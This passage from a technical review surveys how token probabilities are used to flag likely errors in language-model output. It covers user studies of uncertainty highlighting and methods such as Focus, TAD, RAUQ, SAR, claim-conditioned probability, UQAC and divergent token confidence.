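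The edit highlights covered tokens that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed. The researchers set the cut-off for the probability highlights at 0.694 so that both methods coloured about the same amount of code (205 and 203 characters), but the two methods coloured very different tokens.

| Task | Errors in the solution | Low-probability highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Ugly Number | Many, including "end" as a keyword and "true" and "false" without capitals | Missed these errors and marked the correct word "def" |
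| Base 7 | An extra "0" | Marked correct words such as "class" and "return" |
| Most Common Word | "List" and a misused function, "fromkeys" | Caught "fromkeys", missed "List" and marked a comment |

Low probabilities often occurred where correct code could continue in several ways, such as at the start of a new block, at a variable name or at a comparison like "<=".

The Ugly Number solution looks like Ruby, another programming language, in which "end" and lower-case "true" are normal. These two tokens may have scored above the cut-off because the earlier lines were in Ruby. If so, this is a real example of an early mistake leading to confident tokens, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

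| Average result | No highlights | Low probability | Likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task, in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | n/a | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Same tokens left unchanged without highlights | n/a | 76.8% | 53.5% |
| Usefulness of highlights, from 1 to 7 | n/a | 2.9 | 3.9 |

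Highlighting low-probability tokens was not significantly better than showing no highlights. Programmers were significantly faster with the edit highlights than with the probability highlights, but their advantage over no highlights was only marginally significant. The number of unit tests passed did not differ significantly between conditions. The time limit probably hid part of the effect on speed, since 44% of participants ran out of time with edit highlights, compared with 70% in each of the other two conditions.

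The fourth and fifth rows of results separate the choice of tokens from the effect of colouring them. Programmers often changed the tokens in the edit condition even when they were not coloured, and colouring them raised the share changed by another 18 percentage points. Colouring low-probability tokens raised the share of those changed by only 3 points, so the programmers did not simply edit whatever the tool coloured.

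The edit highlights had an unusual advantage because they came from people who had already repaired these exact solutions. A general tool would have to use records of past edits to predict edits to new code. It would also tend to miss the kinds of errors that the programmers in those records may have overlooked. Another approach needs no such records and chooses which tokens to mark by comparing several programs sampled from the model.

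Neither method can highlight missing code. In the Base 7 task, deleting the extra "0" was enough to pass the unit tests but left one special case unhandled. Three of the nine programmers with edit highlights overlooked this case, as did three of ten with probability highlights and two of eleven with none. Among those who overlooked it, the programmers with edit highlights submitted their code sooner than the others. They may have relied too much on the highlights, but the numbers are too small to tell.

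In interviews, several participants said they took a lack of highlights as a sign that the code was correct. One participant raised the problem of dependence, saying that if one token was wrong, "everything after that could be wrong".

### Medical questions

Villavicencio and colleagues tested highlighting on ordinary prose. They asked 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult yes/no questions about medicine and showed them answers from the AI model GPT-4o mini, four of which were right and four wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four displays.

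| Display | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 0.674 | 0.657 | 4.25 |
| One score for the answer | 0.657 | 0.617 | 4.09 |
| A score for each reasoning step | 0.669 | 0.646 | 3.96 |
| Coloured words | 0.730 | 0.648 | 4.16 |

Only the coloured words significantly changed agreement with the AI. They raised it from 0.827 to 0.886 when the AI was right and from 0.517 to 0.573 when it was wrong. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so the extra agreement was with wrong answers about as often as with right ones. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays.

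Dependence between the scores could help explain why the coloured words made people more trusting. A wrong answer with one or two dark words among many pale ones may look reliable overall. But the experiment did not vary how the marks were spread over the text, so it cannot test this explanation.

The study also cannot show that the level of detail made the difference, because the scoring method and the display changed along with it. The word scores came from token probabilities, while the other two conditions used numbers that the model stated when asked. Participants saw the scores as coloured text in one condition, a bar in another and an interactive diagram in the third. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this design as realistic, because each level of detail usually comes with its own scoring method and display.

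Participants checked the AI's answers about as often with coloured words as without them. Scores for reasoning steps reduced checking. The estimated share of answers for which people clicked a link fell from 56% to 32%. Some people used the coloured words as an "attention guide", while others called them "visual noise".

### Coloured measurements in a search tool

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence in favour of probability highlighting. Participants used a search tool based on a language model to choose the car with more cargo space for its length. In a first experiment, without highlighting, the tool tended to give the wrong cargo space for one car. Only 47% of its users chose correctly on that task, compared with 93% of people using a traditional search engine.

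In a second experiment, 120 people used the language model tool, with or without highlighting. The tool used GPT-3 because its newer version did not provide token probabilities. It highlighted only measurements, and showed those with a probability of 50% or less in red. One group also saw measurements above 50% in green. For a number such as 47.2, the tool used the probability of the "47".

| Highlighting | Correct choices on the hard task |
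|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Red only | 53% |
| Red and green | 58% |

Both kinds of highlighting significantly improved accuracy on the hard task, but accuracy on the two routine tasks was similar in all groups. The improvement came mainly from people who saw red highlighting and asked again. Among those who began the hard task by asking for the full comparison, 15 of 31 people with highlighting asked a meaningful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 without it.

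The researchers designed the hard task so that low confidence and error would coincide. They gave the model the true measurements for every query in that task except the first, so the first answer often contained mistakes with low scores, and asking again usually gave the correct figures. The experiment shows that people can make good use of accurate warnings, but not that token probabilities usually provide them.

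Colouring only measurements also avoids much of the trouble with a general cut-off. A measurement has few acceptable wordings, so a low score is less likely to reflect a choice between synonyms. The reader also needs these numbers to make the decision. Dependent errors remain a problem, because a ratio that the model calculates from a wrong figure for cargo space could still have a high score.

Microsoft presents both approaches as design examples: probability highlighting in *Uncertainty highlighting* and edit highlighting in *Visual uncertainty highlighting*. On both pages, Microsoft warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with actual users.

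### When an error has no flag

None of these three studies isolates dependence between scores as the cause of its results. A direct test would give readers the same text with different flags. One group would see a flag only on the first wrong word, and another would also see flags on the words that follow from it. A third group could see as many flags as the second, but with the extra ones on unrelated words, to separate the effect of where the flags are from the effect of how many there are.

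A 2008 dictation experiment suggests what such a test might find. Vertanen and Kristensson (*On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*) asked 16 people to find errors in transcripts of their own speech, with and without red underlining of low-confidence words.

| Errors | Found without underlining | Found with underlining |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence, visibly underlined when the feature was on | 81% | 92% |
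| High confidence, never visibly underlined | 82% | 71% |
| All errors | 81% | 84% |

The improvement on underlined errors was statistically significant. The drop on errors that were not underlined was about as large but not significant (*p* = 0.085), and the small overall gain was not significant either. If the drop is real, highlighting makes people less likely to notice the errors it misses. In generated text, these would include many of the words that follow from an earlier mistake.

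In Kuhn and colleagues' newer experiment, 36 people corrected German transcripts while listening to the recording once. Their corrections reduced the error rate by 47% without highlighting, by 48% when about 4% of words had a wavy underline, and by 45% when 13–21% of words did. These differences were not significant. With fewer underlines, the odds that participants would change a word were 2.64 times as high if it was underlined, but with more underlines, the odds did not differ significantly between underlined words and others.

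### Whether more accurate flags would be enough

Better scores might not solve the problem for readers. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 professional translators correct the same machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw no highlights, while others saw highlights based on a trained error detector, the translation model's uncertainty, or earlier human edits. The uncertainty method ran the model ten times with random parts of the network switched off and measured how much each token's log-probability varied.

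No kind of highlight made the translators consistently faster. Highlights led translators into Italian to edit more of the text (12–16%, compared with 5% without highlights) and translators into Dutch to edit less (9–11%, compared with 14%). The clearest benefit was that translators with highlights edited 16–20% more of the 13 serious errors that the researchers had planted, such as reversed numbers and negated statements.

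Most of the translators nevertheless said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. This was true even of highlights based on earlier human edits, which matched the translators' own changes best. Some found the highlights distracting, and some began to ignore them after noticing errors that were not highlighted.

Helping readers decide what to do about a flag may matter as much as the flag's accuracy. Mei and colleagues asked 18 people to check long AI answers before passing them to a teammate, and limited the number of checks they could make. One display labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other, U-Lens, ranked the doubtful items, explained each one and suggested what to do about it. Both used the same trained scoring model, though U-Lens used extra methods for some items. Participants checked more efficiently with U-Lens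 and reported a lower workload. The study compared whole displays, so it does not show which feature helped.

U-Lens can also flag a conflict between two parts of a text. Mei and colleagues added this feature after an earlier study in which 12 people read AI answers and marked whatever seemed doubtful. One reader asked how an object could have been first detected in 1968 when the same text said people had observed it in 1054. A cut-off applied to each word would miss such a conflict if both dates had high scores.

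## Carrying earlier doubt forward to later words

In the Haydn sentence, the highlighter misses the birthplace and the year because their scores do not reflect the doubt about "Haydn". Several methods try to correct this by lowering a word's confidence when the words it depends on were doubtful. They use the model's attention weights to estimate how strongly each word depends on each earlier one.

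### Attention as a measure of dependence

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, small components that gather information from the text so far. For each new token, a head gives every token up to that point a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A weight of 0.7 means that 70% of what the head gathers comes from that token. Llama-3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so there are 1,024 weights for every pair of tokens, and a method that uses them has to select or combine them. Reading the weights takes little extra computation because the model already calculates them, but it requires access to the model's internals.

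Attention is only a stand-in for the dependence of one word's correctness on another's. A head may put most of its weight on "in", the word just before "Rohrau", for grammatical reasons, although the birthplace depends on "Haydn". In a 2024 version of their paper, Vazhentsev and colleagues found that when Gemma 7B answered questions, the token just before the new one had the highest weight in 76% of cases. They used this to justify the simplified model in which each token depends only on the one before it.

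### Focus: a penalty for relying on doubtful words

*Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) presents Focus, an early method that uses attention to carry doubt from earlier words to later ones. The paper's main example is a generated biography of the gymnast Mackenzie Caquatto, which falsely says twice that she competed at the 2012 Summer Olympics. The first "2012" had a much lower probability than the second, and the model's attention was largely on the first mention when it reached the second.

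Focus scores only keywords, which are names, dates, numbers and other nouns. A keyword's own doubt is

$$h_i = -\ln p_i + 2^{H_i}$$

where *H*ᵢ is the entropy in bits. The second term is roughly the number of candidates that the model is choosing among. Focus then adds a penalty for doubt in earlier keywords:

$$\hat h_i = h_i + \gamma \sum_{j<i} w_{ij}\,\hat h_j$$

The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is the highest attention from keyword *i* to keyword *j* in any head or layer, rescaled so that the weights for each keyword add up to 1. The constant γ, set to 0.9, reduces doubt each time it passes from one keyword to another.

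Suppose that in the Haydn sentence "symphony" has a doubt of 1.2, "Haydn" 4.0 and "Rohrau" 1.3. "Haydn" has only one earlier keyword, so its total is 4.0 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 5.08. If the weights for "Rohrau" are 0.8 on "Haydn" and 0.2 on "symphony", its total is

$$1.3 + 0.9\,(0.8 \times 5.08 + 0.2 \times 1.2) \approx 5.17$$

The birthplace now looks as doubtful as the composer. In a real case, a biography of the politician C. V. Ananda Bose repeated a false sentence about a United Nations delegation, changing only the year. The penalty raised the repeated sentence's score from 1.36 to 53.53.

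The penalty also grows with position, even when there is no doubt. The second term of *h* is at least 1, so a keyword with a probability of 1 still scores 1. A chain of such keywords, each drawing only on the one before, would score 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on towards 10.

Zhang and colleagues tested Focus on 238 biographies by text-davinci-003, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, in which people had marked each sentence as accurate or not. GPT-3's attention weights were not available, so they ran the finished texts through an open model, LLaMA-30B, to get both the probabilities and the attention. Adding the penalty for earlier doubt raised the rank correlation between the scores and human judgements of whole biographies from 0.45 to 0.56. Two further corrections, for the type of name and for rare words, raised it to 0.73. These two do not involve earlier doubt, yet they produced most of the total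 gain.

As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the penalty depends only on earlier keywords. In LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.focus*, a keyword's penalty depends on all earlier tokens, so later comparisons may involve a slightly different method.

### TAD: learning the dependence from marked answers

Vazhentsev and colleagues argue that a fixed formula for the dependence would be too hard to design, so their method, TAD (trainable attention-based dependency), learns the dependence from data. TAD produced the score of 0.75 in the "Spanish" example.

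The 2024 version tried to estimate the missing term, *p*(T given F). Its simpler form labelled a token right if it appeared anywhere in a reference answer, put these labels into the total-probability formula, and solved for the missing term. This requires dividing by the chance that the previous token was wrong, which is zero whenever that token is labelled right. The labelling would also count a correct synonym as wrong if it didn't appear in the reference answer.

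The version of TAD published in 2025 predicts a token's unconditional confidence directly. Its inputs are the token's probability and, for each of the ten tokens before it, that token's probability, the confidence TAD has already given it, and all the attention weights to it. A linear regression turns these inputs, which for Llama-3.1 8B are 10,261 numbers per token, into one confidence score.

The regression is trained on answers of known quality. For most tasks, an automatic scorer measures quality as the similarity in meaning between the whole answer and a reference answer. For multiple-choice questions and school maths, quality is whether the answer is right. Every token in an answer has the same target, so the 22 copied words in the "Spanish" answer would all have the same low target as the wrong name.

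TAD is trained in two stages because its inputs include its own confidence in earlier tokens, which only a trained model can supply. The first stage fits a regression on the token probabilities alone. The second fits a new regression on all the inputs, using the first regression's predictions as the confidence in earlier tokens. The average prediction rejection ratio (PRR) on Llama-3.1 8B was 0.545 with both stages and 0.238 with only one.

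When TAD scores a new answer, it uses the first token's probability as that token's confidence. It then works through the answer in order, and each token's confidence becomes an input for computing the confidences of the next ten tokens. The answer's uncertainty is 1 minus the average confidence.

The table gives PRRs for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over the datasets for each task. Perplexity ranks answers exactly as the geometric mean does.

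| Task | Sequence probability | Perplexity | TAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Translation | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Questions with long answers | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Questions with short answers | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Multiple choice | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

On Gemma-2 9B and Qwen-2.5 7B, the average over all eleven datasets was also more than 0.2 higher with TAD than with either simple score.

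Not all of this improvement comes from carrying doubt forward. The multiple-choice answers had at most three tokens, so there was little earlier doubt to carry forward, yet TAD's PRR on them was 0.72, compared with 0.54 for sequence probability. Training on marked answers is an advantage in itself. For a fairer comparison, Vazhentsev and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the quality of the whole answer directly. Its average PRR on seven datasets was 0.511, compared with 0.538 for TAD. The network was better on translation, and TAD's largest advantage was on long medical answers.

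### RAUQ: one head per layer, one token back

RAUQ (recurrent attention-based uncertainty quantification) needs no training and is based on an observation by Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*. When they asked Llama-3.1 8B what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait, it answered with a falcon instead of gloves and a dagger. One attention head in the 29th layer gave the previous token a fairly high weight throughout the answer except at "falcon", where the weight dropped sharply. The researchers saw similar drops in other models, always in a small number of heads.

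In each layer, RAUQ picks the head with the highest average attention to the previous token over the whole answer. The confidence of the first token is its probability, *P*₁. For every later token,

$$c_i = a\,P_i + (1-a)\,A_{i,i-1}\,c_{i-1}$$

where *A* is the chosen head's weight on the previous token and *a* sets the balance between the token's own probability and what comes from before. A layer's uncertainty is the average of −ln *c*ᵢ over the answer, and the final score is the highest value among the layers in the middle third of the model. With *a* = 1, the score ranks answers exactly as perplexity does.

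For base models, which have not been trained further to act as chat assistants, the researchers set *a* to 0.2. The table applies this to three tokens in a single layer. The probabilities in the first row come from the earlier worked example, and the attention weights are invented.

| Probabilities | Attention to previous token | *c*₁ | *c*₂ | *c*₃ | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
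| 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.1, 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.79 |

In the first row, the second token's confidence is 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.42, and the third's is 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.42 = 0.43. Both are far below the reported 0.98, as intended. The plain average of −ln *P* for the three tokens is only 0.32.

Confidence still falls in the second row, even though it has no doubtful token. With these weights it would level off at about 0.45, however long the text continued. The values of *c* are therefore useful only for comparing answers, not as chances of being right.

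In the third row, attention drops at the second token, as it did at "falcon". The second token's confidence is therefore lower than in the first row, even though the token before it was almost certain. In Focus, more attention to a doubtful word means more doubt, whereas in RAUQ, more attention to the previous token always means more confidence, even when that token was doubtful. RAUQ therefore combines two signals, the confidence of earlier tokens and a drop in attention, and only the first concerns dependence between scores.

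### Results and the contribution of earlier confidence

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested RAUQ on twelve datasets of questions, summaries and translations, with nine models from 360 million to 70 billion parameters. The table gives the average PRR across the twelve datasets for the four main models.

| Model | Sequence probability | Perplexity | RAUQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.342 | 0.370 | 0.413 |
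| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.291 | 0.331 | 0.335 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.357 | 0.385 | 0.422 |
| Falcon-3 10B | 0.301 | 0.326 | 0.351 |

RAUQ's gains over perplexity are modest, and negligible for Qwen, but it added only 0.3% to the running time. On Llama, the gains were clearest in translation. The researchers examined wrong answers that RAUQ had rated as safe and found that most of them repeated common misconceptions. RAUQ carries forward doubt about earlier words, so it has nothing to carry forward if the model is confident in its first mistake.

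The researchers tested variants of the formula on Llama-3.1 8B to find out which part of it matters. The first row below shows perplexity for comparison.

| What the confidence score uses besides the token's own probability | Average PRR |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.370 |
| Confidence of the previous token, without attention | 0.330 |
| Attention, without the previous token | 0.388 |
| Attention times the previous token's probability | 0.399 |
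| Attention times the previous token's confidence (RAUQ) | 0.413 |

Carrying confidence forward without attention was worse than not carrying it forward at all. With attention, it raised the average PRR from 0.388 to 0.413. The PRR rose from 0.387 to 0.464 on summaries of dialogues, but fell from 0.412 to 0.370 on one set of news summaries.

The recursion has much less influence in models trained to follow instructions, which are the ones most people use. For these models, the researchers replaced the token's probability with a score based on entropy and set *a* to 0.9, so at most a tenth of the previous token's confidence passes to the next. On the two such models they tested, RAUQ's average PRR was 0.379, compared with 0.365 for plain average entropy and 0.334 for perplexity. Most of RAUQ's lead over perplexity therefore seems to come from using entropy.

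### Whether attention is the right stand-in

One way to test the role of attention is to replace it with layer integrated gradients, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. In RAUQ, this replacement lowered the average PRR on seven datasets only from 0.444 to 0.440. In TAD, a similar replacement lowered the average on six datasets from about 0.62 to 0.48. So RAUQ does not need attention specifically, while TAD seems to use information in the attention weights that the gradients lack.

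Neither result shows that the weights measure how one word's correctness depends on another's. A direct test would replace "Haydn" with "Mozart", let the model continue, and check whether the words with high weights on the name are the ones that change.

An outside test also casts some doubt on the choice of a single head. Vazhentsev and colleagues had found that averaging over all the heads in a layer hid most of the difference between right and wrong answers. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) compared the two options on six instruction-tuned models, using an earlier version of RAUQ. Averaging gave a slightly higher AUROC in five of them, such as 0.801 against 0.794 for Llama. Both options did better than perplexity in nearly every case. However, Hajji and colleagues tuned *a* on some of the data they used for the comparison, so all the RAUQ figures are somewhat optimistic.

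### How far back to look

RAUQ draws directly on only one earlier token, so older doubt has to pass through every token in between. With *a* = 0.2 and an attention weight of 0.7, each step keeps 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the effect. If every word and the comma are single tokens, "Rohrau" comes six tokens after "Haydn", so about 3% of the effect reaches the birthplace and about 1% reaches the year, two tokens later. Focus avoids this problem because a keyword can draw directly on any earlier keyword, including one several sentences back.

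Vazhentsev and colleagues chose to use only the previous token because attention to it differed most between right and wrong answers. The difference was smaller for the token before that and almost absent further back. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025), which covers small networks trained to detect false claims, likewise reports the best results using attention to only the last one to five tokens. Both findings concern how well attention reveals a mistake at the current token, so they do not show that a fact depends only on nearby words.

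Results for TAD give some evidence that looking back more than one token helps. Its average PRR across seven datasets rose from 0.50 with one previous token to 0.54 with ten, and about half of that gain came from the medical questions, where PRR rose from 0.496 to 0.624. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper reports identical results on all seven datasets for the version with one previous token and a version without attention, which suggests a mistake in one of the tables.

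Hajji and colleagues replaced attention to the previous token with average attention to the entire text so far, including the prompt. This changed the results little overall. On questions about passages that contradict themselves, it raised the AUROC for Qwen-2.5 7B from 0.709 to 0.722. Perplexity scored 0.504 on the same questions, no better than guessing. Their version still carried confidence forward from only the previous token, so it does not test whether doubt about a distant word should carry directly to a later one.

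### New kinds of text

A trained method can learn patterns that hold only for its training data. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained TAD on some sets of questions and tested it on others, its average PRR was 0.434, slightly better than the 0.419 of sequence probability. When they trained it on questions and tested it on summaries and translations, its PRR was only 0.107, compared with 0.299 for sequence probability.

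The RAUQ paper reports a larger drop in performance. TAD averaged 0.538 over ten datasets when trained on the same dataset it was tested on, but 0.220 when trained on all the others. On the same ten, RAUQ scored 0.432 and plain sequence probability about 0.37. The researchers, several of whom had also developed TAD, conclude that such supervised methods generalise poorly. TAD is therefore the better choice for a developer with a fixed task and at least several hundred marked answers, and RAUQ for one whose users may ask for anything.

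### Counting the same doubt twice

Multiplying confidences that already include earlier doubt counts that doubt repeatedly, as with the unconditional chances in the earlier worked example. Both TAD and RAUQ avoid the product. RAUQ averages the logarithms, and on Llama-3.1 8B its PRR was 0.413 with the average and 0.198 with the sum, which ranks answers in the same order as the product. For TAD, the average confidence gave 0.543 and the sum of logarithms gave 0.420. The sum was better only in a few cases, including multiple-choice questions, where answers are very short.

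These comparisons support averaging, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from avoiding double counting, because the sum also penalises length. The penalty is large in RAUQ. Once confidence has settled at 0.45, every further token adds about 0.8 to the sum, even if the model gives that token a probability near 1. With plain probabilities, a token scored 0.99 adds only 0.01.

Averaging does not remove the repetition either, and RAUQ relies on that repetition. In the earlier 23-token answer, the first token scored 0.20 and the rest 0.99. If attention is 0.7 throughout, the low first score raises RAUQ's uncertainty about 2.3 times as much as it raises the plain average of −ln *P*. This helps offset the 22 high-scoring tokens, but RAUQ is still far from treating them all as dependent on the first.

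### Correct words and corrections

Carrying doubt forward can also make correct words look doubtful. If a text names the wrong composer of a symphony and then says that Vienna is in Austria, the second statement is still true, but Focus would penalise it for any attention to the composer's name. Zhang and colleagues found that most results improved as γ rose but worsened above 0.8, which suggests that it is possible to carry too much doubt forward.

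The tests of TAD and RAUQ cannot show how often this happens, because they rank whole answers. TAD's training makes the problem harder to avoid, because its regression uses the same target for every fact in an answer, even when nine are right and one is wrong. TAD can score every token, but a good PRR for answers is no evidence that its token scores would make good highlights.

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, tested scores at a finer level, on individual names and other short units, using 17 models to compute them. A later version, *HalluEntity*, reports 18,785 marked units. Scores based on the probabilities of single tokens flagged too many units as false. Methods that take context into account, apparently including Focus, did better but still often failed to locate the errors.

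None of the three methods has a separate rule for corrections, such as the earlier example "wait, the problem says 3, not 7". Focus can only add doubt, and a correction has to refer to the mistake, so the correct "3" may inherit a large penalty from the wrong number. In RAUQ the old doubt soon fades, but it fades just as quickly when the model builds on the mistake. TAD could in principle learn to distinguish corrected mistakes from those the model builds on, because all the tokens of an answer that ends correctly have a high target, including those of the mistake. But its inputs cover only the last ten tokens, so they would directly include the correction only for a short stretch of text.

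## Weighting, selecting and grouping tokens

Focus, TAD and RAUQ change the confidence of individual words. Other methods keep the scores the model computed and change how much each one counts. In the 23-token answer that began with "Spanish", such a method would try to keep the one doubtful score and discount the 22 high scores of the words copied from the question.

### Weights based on meaning

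SAR (shifting attention to relevance), which Duan and colleagues published in 2024, gives more weight to tokens that matter to the meaning. It deletes each token in turn and uses a separate model to measure how similar the shortened text is to the original. If *g*ᵢ is the similarity after deleting token *i*, the token's weight and the uncertainty of the answer are

$$w_i = \frac{1-g_i}{\sum_j (1-g_j)}, \qquad U = -\sum_i w_i \ln p_i$$

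Suppose that deleting "Spanish", the first token, lowers the similarity to 0.56, while deleting any of the other 22 tokens lowers it only to 0.98. "Spanish" then gets half the total weight. With the earlier scores of 0.20 for "Spanish" and 0.99 for each of the others, *U* is 0.81, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.45. The geometric mean, which weights all tokens equally, was 0.92.

SAR gives less weight to words that add little to the meaning, but it doesn't help when the words that follow from a mistake are important. In the Haydn sentence, the composer, birthplace and year all matter. If they share the weight equally, their scores of 0.40, 0.93 and 0.97 give a confidence of 0.71, although all three are wrong.

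Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found no consistent benefit from SAR when they tested it on two Llama models in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*. Its average AUROC was slightly below that of plain token entropy on both (0.656 against 0.676, and 0.658 against 0.670). SAR did better on trivia questions, but on a set of school maths problems it scored 0.397 with the smaller model, which is worse than guessing.

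Fadeeva and colleagues introduced claim-conditioned probability in the same year to deal with a different redundancy, in which several candidates for a token would make the same claim. A separate model compares the leading candidates with the token that was chosen. Let *E* be the candidates that preserve the claim, including the chosen token, and *C* those that contradict it. The token's new score is

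$$\mathrm{CCP}_i = \frac{\sum_{v\in E} p(v \mid \text{prefix})}{\sum_{v\in E\cup C} p(v \mid \text{prefix})}$$

Candidates that neither preserve nor contradict the claim drop out of the calculation. For "big" in the whale sentence, "large", "big" and "huge" preserve the claim, while "marine" makes a different one and drops out, so the score rises from 0.40 to 0.95/0.95, or 1. Real doubt about the claim still lowers the score. If the candidates for the composer were "Haydn" at 0.40, "Mozart" at 0.35 and "an" at 0.25, "an" would drop out and the score for "Haydn" would be 0.40/0.75, or 0.53. The uncertainty of a whole claim is 1 minus the product of its tokens' scores.

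Claim-conditioned probability corrects for the choice of wording, but every probability in the formula still depends on the prefix. After "Haydn", the model's main candidate for the birthplace is Rohrau, where Haydn was born, so "Rohrau" still gets a high confidence score even if "Haydn" is wrong.

### Tracing an answer back through the reasoning

When an answer follows long reasoning, its own tokens score close to 1 because the reasoning has already settled them. UQAC (uncertainty quantification with attention chain), which Li and colleagues proposed in 2025, looks for the tokens in the reasoning that the answer rests on and includes their probabilities. It does this in four steps:

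1. **Trace back.** Starting from the answer, UQAC uses attention weights to find up to three earlier tokens that had the most influence on it. It then does the same for those tokens, and repeats this until it finds no new tokens in the reasoning.
2. **Filter.** It keeps at most ten of these tokens, choosing those whose internal representations are most similar to the answer's.
3. **Vary.** It considers other tokens that the model could have written at each of these positions, if their probability was above 0.01. It changes only one token at a time.
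4. **Sum.** It adds up the joint probability of the answer and the selected tokens over the original version and all the changed ones.

The raw attention weights need correction before the first step, because models give a lot of attention to the most recent tokens and to the first token in the sequence, whatever those tokens mean. UQAC reduces the weights of the last ten tokens and sets the weight of the first token in the sequence to zero. It also uses only the 16 attention heads that concentrate most on a few tokens, and ignores function words. The resulting chain contained less than a tenth of the tokens in the response.

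With *S* for the set of versions and *a* for the selected tokens in one version, the final score is

$$\tilde p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{a\in S} p(\text{answer}, a \mid \text{prompt})$$

On average, UQAC summed over about seven versions, including the original, instead of over all chains of reasoning, which would be impossible. In the earlier example of a model with two ways to reason, if a single token decides between them, UQAC's sum gives the exact probability of the answer 12, which is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60.

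In real reasoning, a different early token would usually lead to different text after it, but UQAC keeps the other tokens fixed. If the later text still gives the total as 12, the answer 12 can remain likely despite the change. The sum also omits entirely different lines of reasoning that would reach the same answer.

Li and colleagues tested UQAC on nine models with up to 9 billion parameters. The table gives average results on MATH, a set of competition problems. Each score is a product of token probabilities, except the last, which is a sum of such products.

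| Tokens that count | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.739 | 0.437 |
| Whole response | 0.790 | 0.500 |
| Answer and full attention chain | 0.686 | 0.428 |
| Answer and at most ten chain tokens | 0.680 | 0.216 |
| The same tokens, summed over alternatives | 0.695 | 0.258 |

Most of the improvement in calibration came from limiting the chain to ten tokens. Summing over alternatives improved the ranking slightly but made calibration worse, as it also did on school maths and a set of hard reasoning tasks. The extra terms can only raise a score, so the scores must already have been too high on the whole.

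On MATH, UQAC ranked answers no better than simpler scores did. The product over the whole response had the highest AUROC, partly because wrong answers tended to be longer and the product is lower for longer responses. Tracing through attention made only a modest difference. When the researchers skipped it on three small models and chose the ten tokens by similarity alone, the average AUROC fell by 1 to 2 points on each of the three sets of problems.

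The researchers balanced each test set to contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a low ECE in this test does not guarantee good calibration on a model's ordinary mix of answers. On a balanced set, a constant score of 0.5 would have an ECE of zero while carrying no information. A score that is always near 1, or always near 0, would have an ECE of about 0.5.

### Does the number of tokens carry the signal?

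UQAC's product depends on both the probabilities of the selected tokens and their number. *Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated these two factors by keeping the tokens that UQAC had selected in each response but replacing their probabilities. In one version, every selected token received the average token probability of the whole response, and in another, a constant shared by all of a model's responses to a dataset.

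Both replacements generally lowered the ECE. With a shared constant *c* and *k* selected tokens, the score is *c*ᵏ. If *c* is 0.95, a response with 5 selected tokens scores 0.77 and one with 20 scores 0.36, regardless of how confident the model was in any of them. The token probabilities UQAC uses may therefore contribute little to its calibration.

This test covered only the Qwen2.5 family and used the plain product over the attention chain, not the version that sums over alternatives. The researchers also balanced right and wrong answers, as in the original UQAC tests, so any change that moves overly high scores towards 0.5 lowers the ECE, even if it adds no information.

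The AUROC is more informative here because a change in the general level of the scores does not affect it. Replacing UQAC's own probabilities with the response's average probability also improved the ranking, raising the average AUROC from 0.616 to 0.667 across eight models and four sets of maths problems. But both versions ranked answers worse than the plain average over all tokens, which had an AUROC of 0.727, so UQAC's selection was not a good guide to correctness in this test.

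### Counting disagreements between two models

Li, Liu and colleagues then looked for a more useful set of tokens to count. Their method, divergent token confidence (DTC), has a second model read the finished response and compute its own probabilities for the next token at every position. A token is divergent if the two models' probabilities differ by more than a set limit. The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

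$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \tfrac12 H(P) - \tfrac12 H(Q)$$

where *P* and *Q* are the two models' distributions and *H* is the entropy. Measured in bits, it is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. If one model gives two candidates probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 0.53. That is just above the limit of 0.50 used for the Qwen2.5 models.

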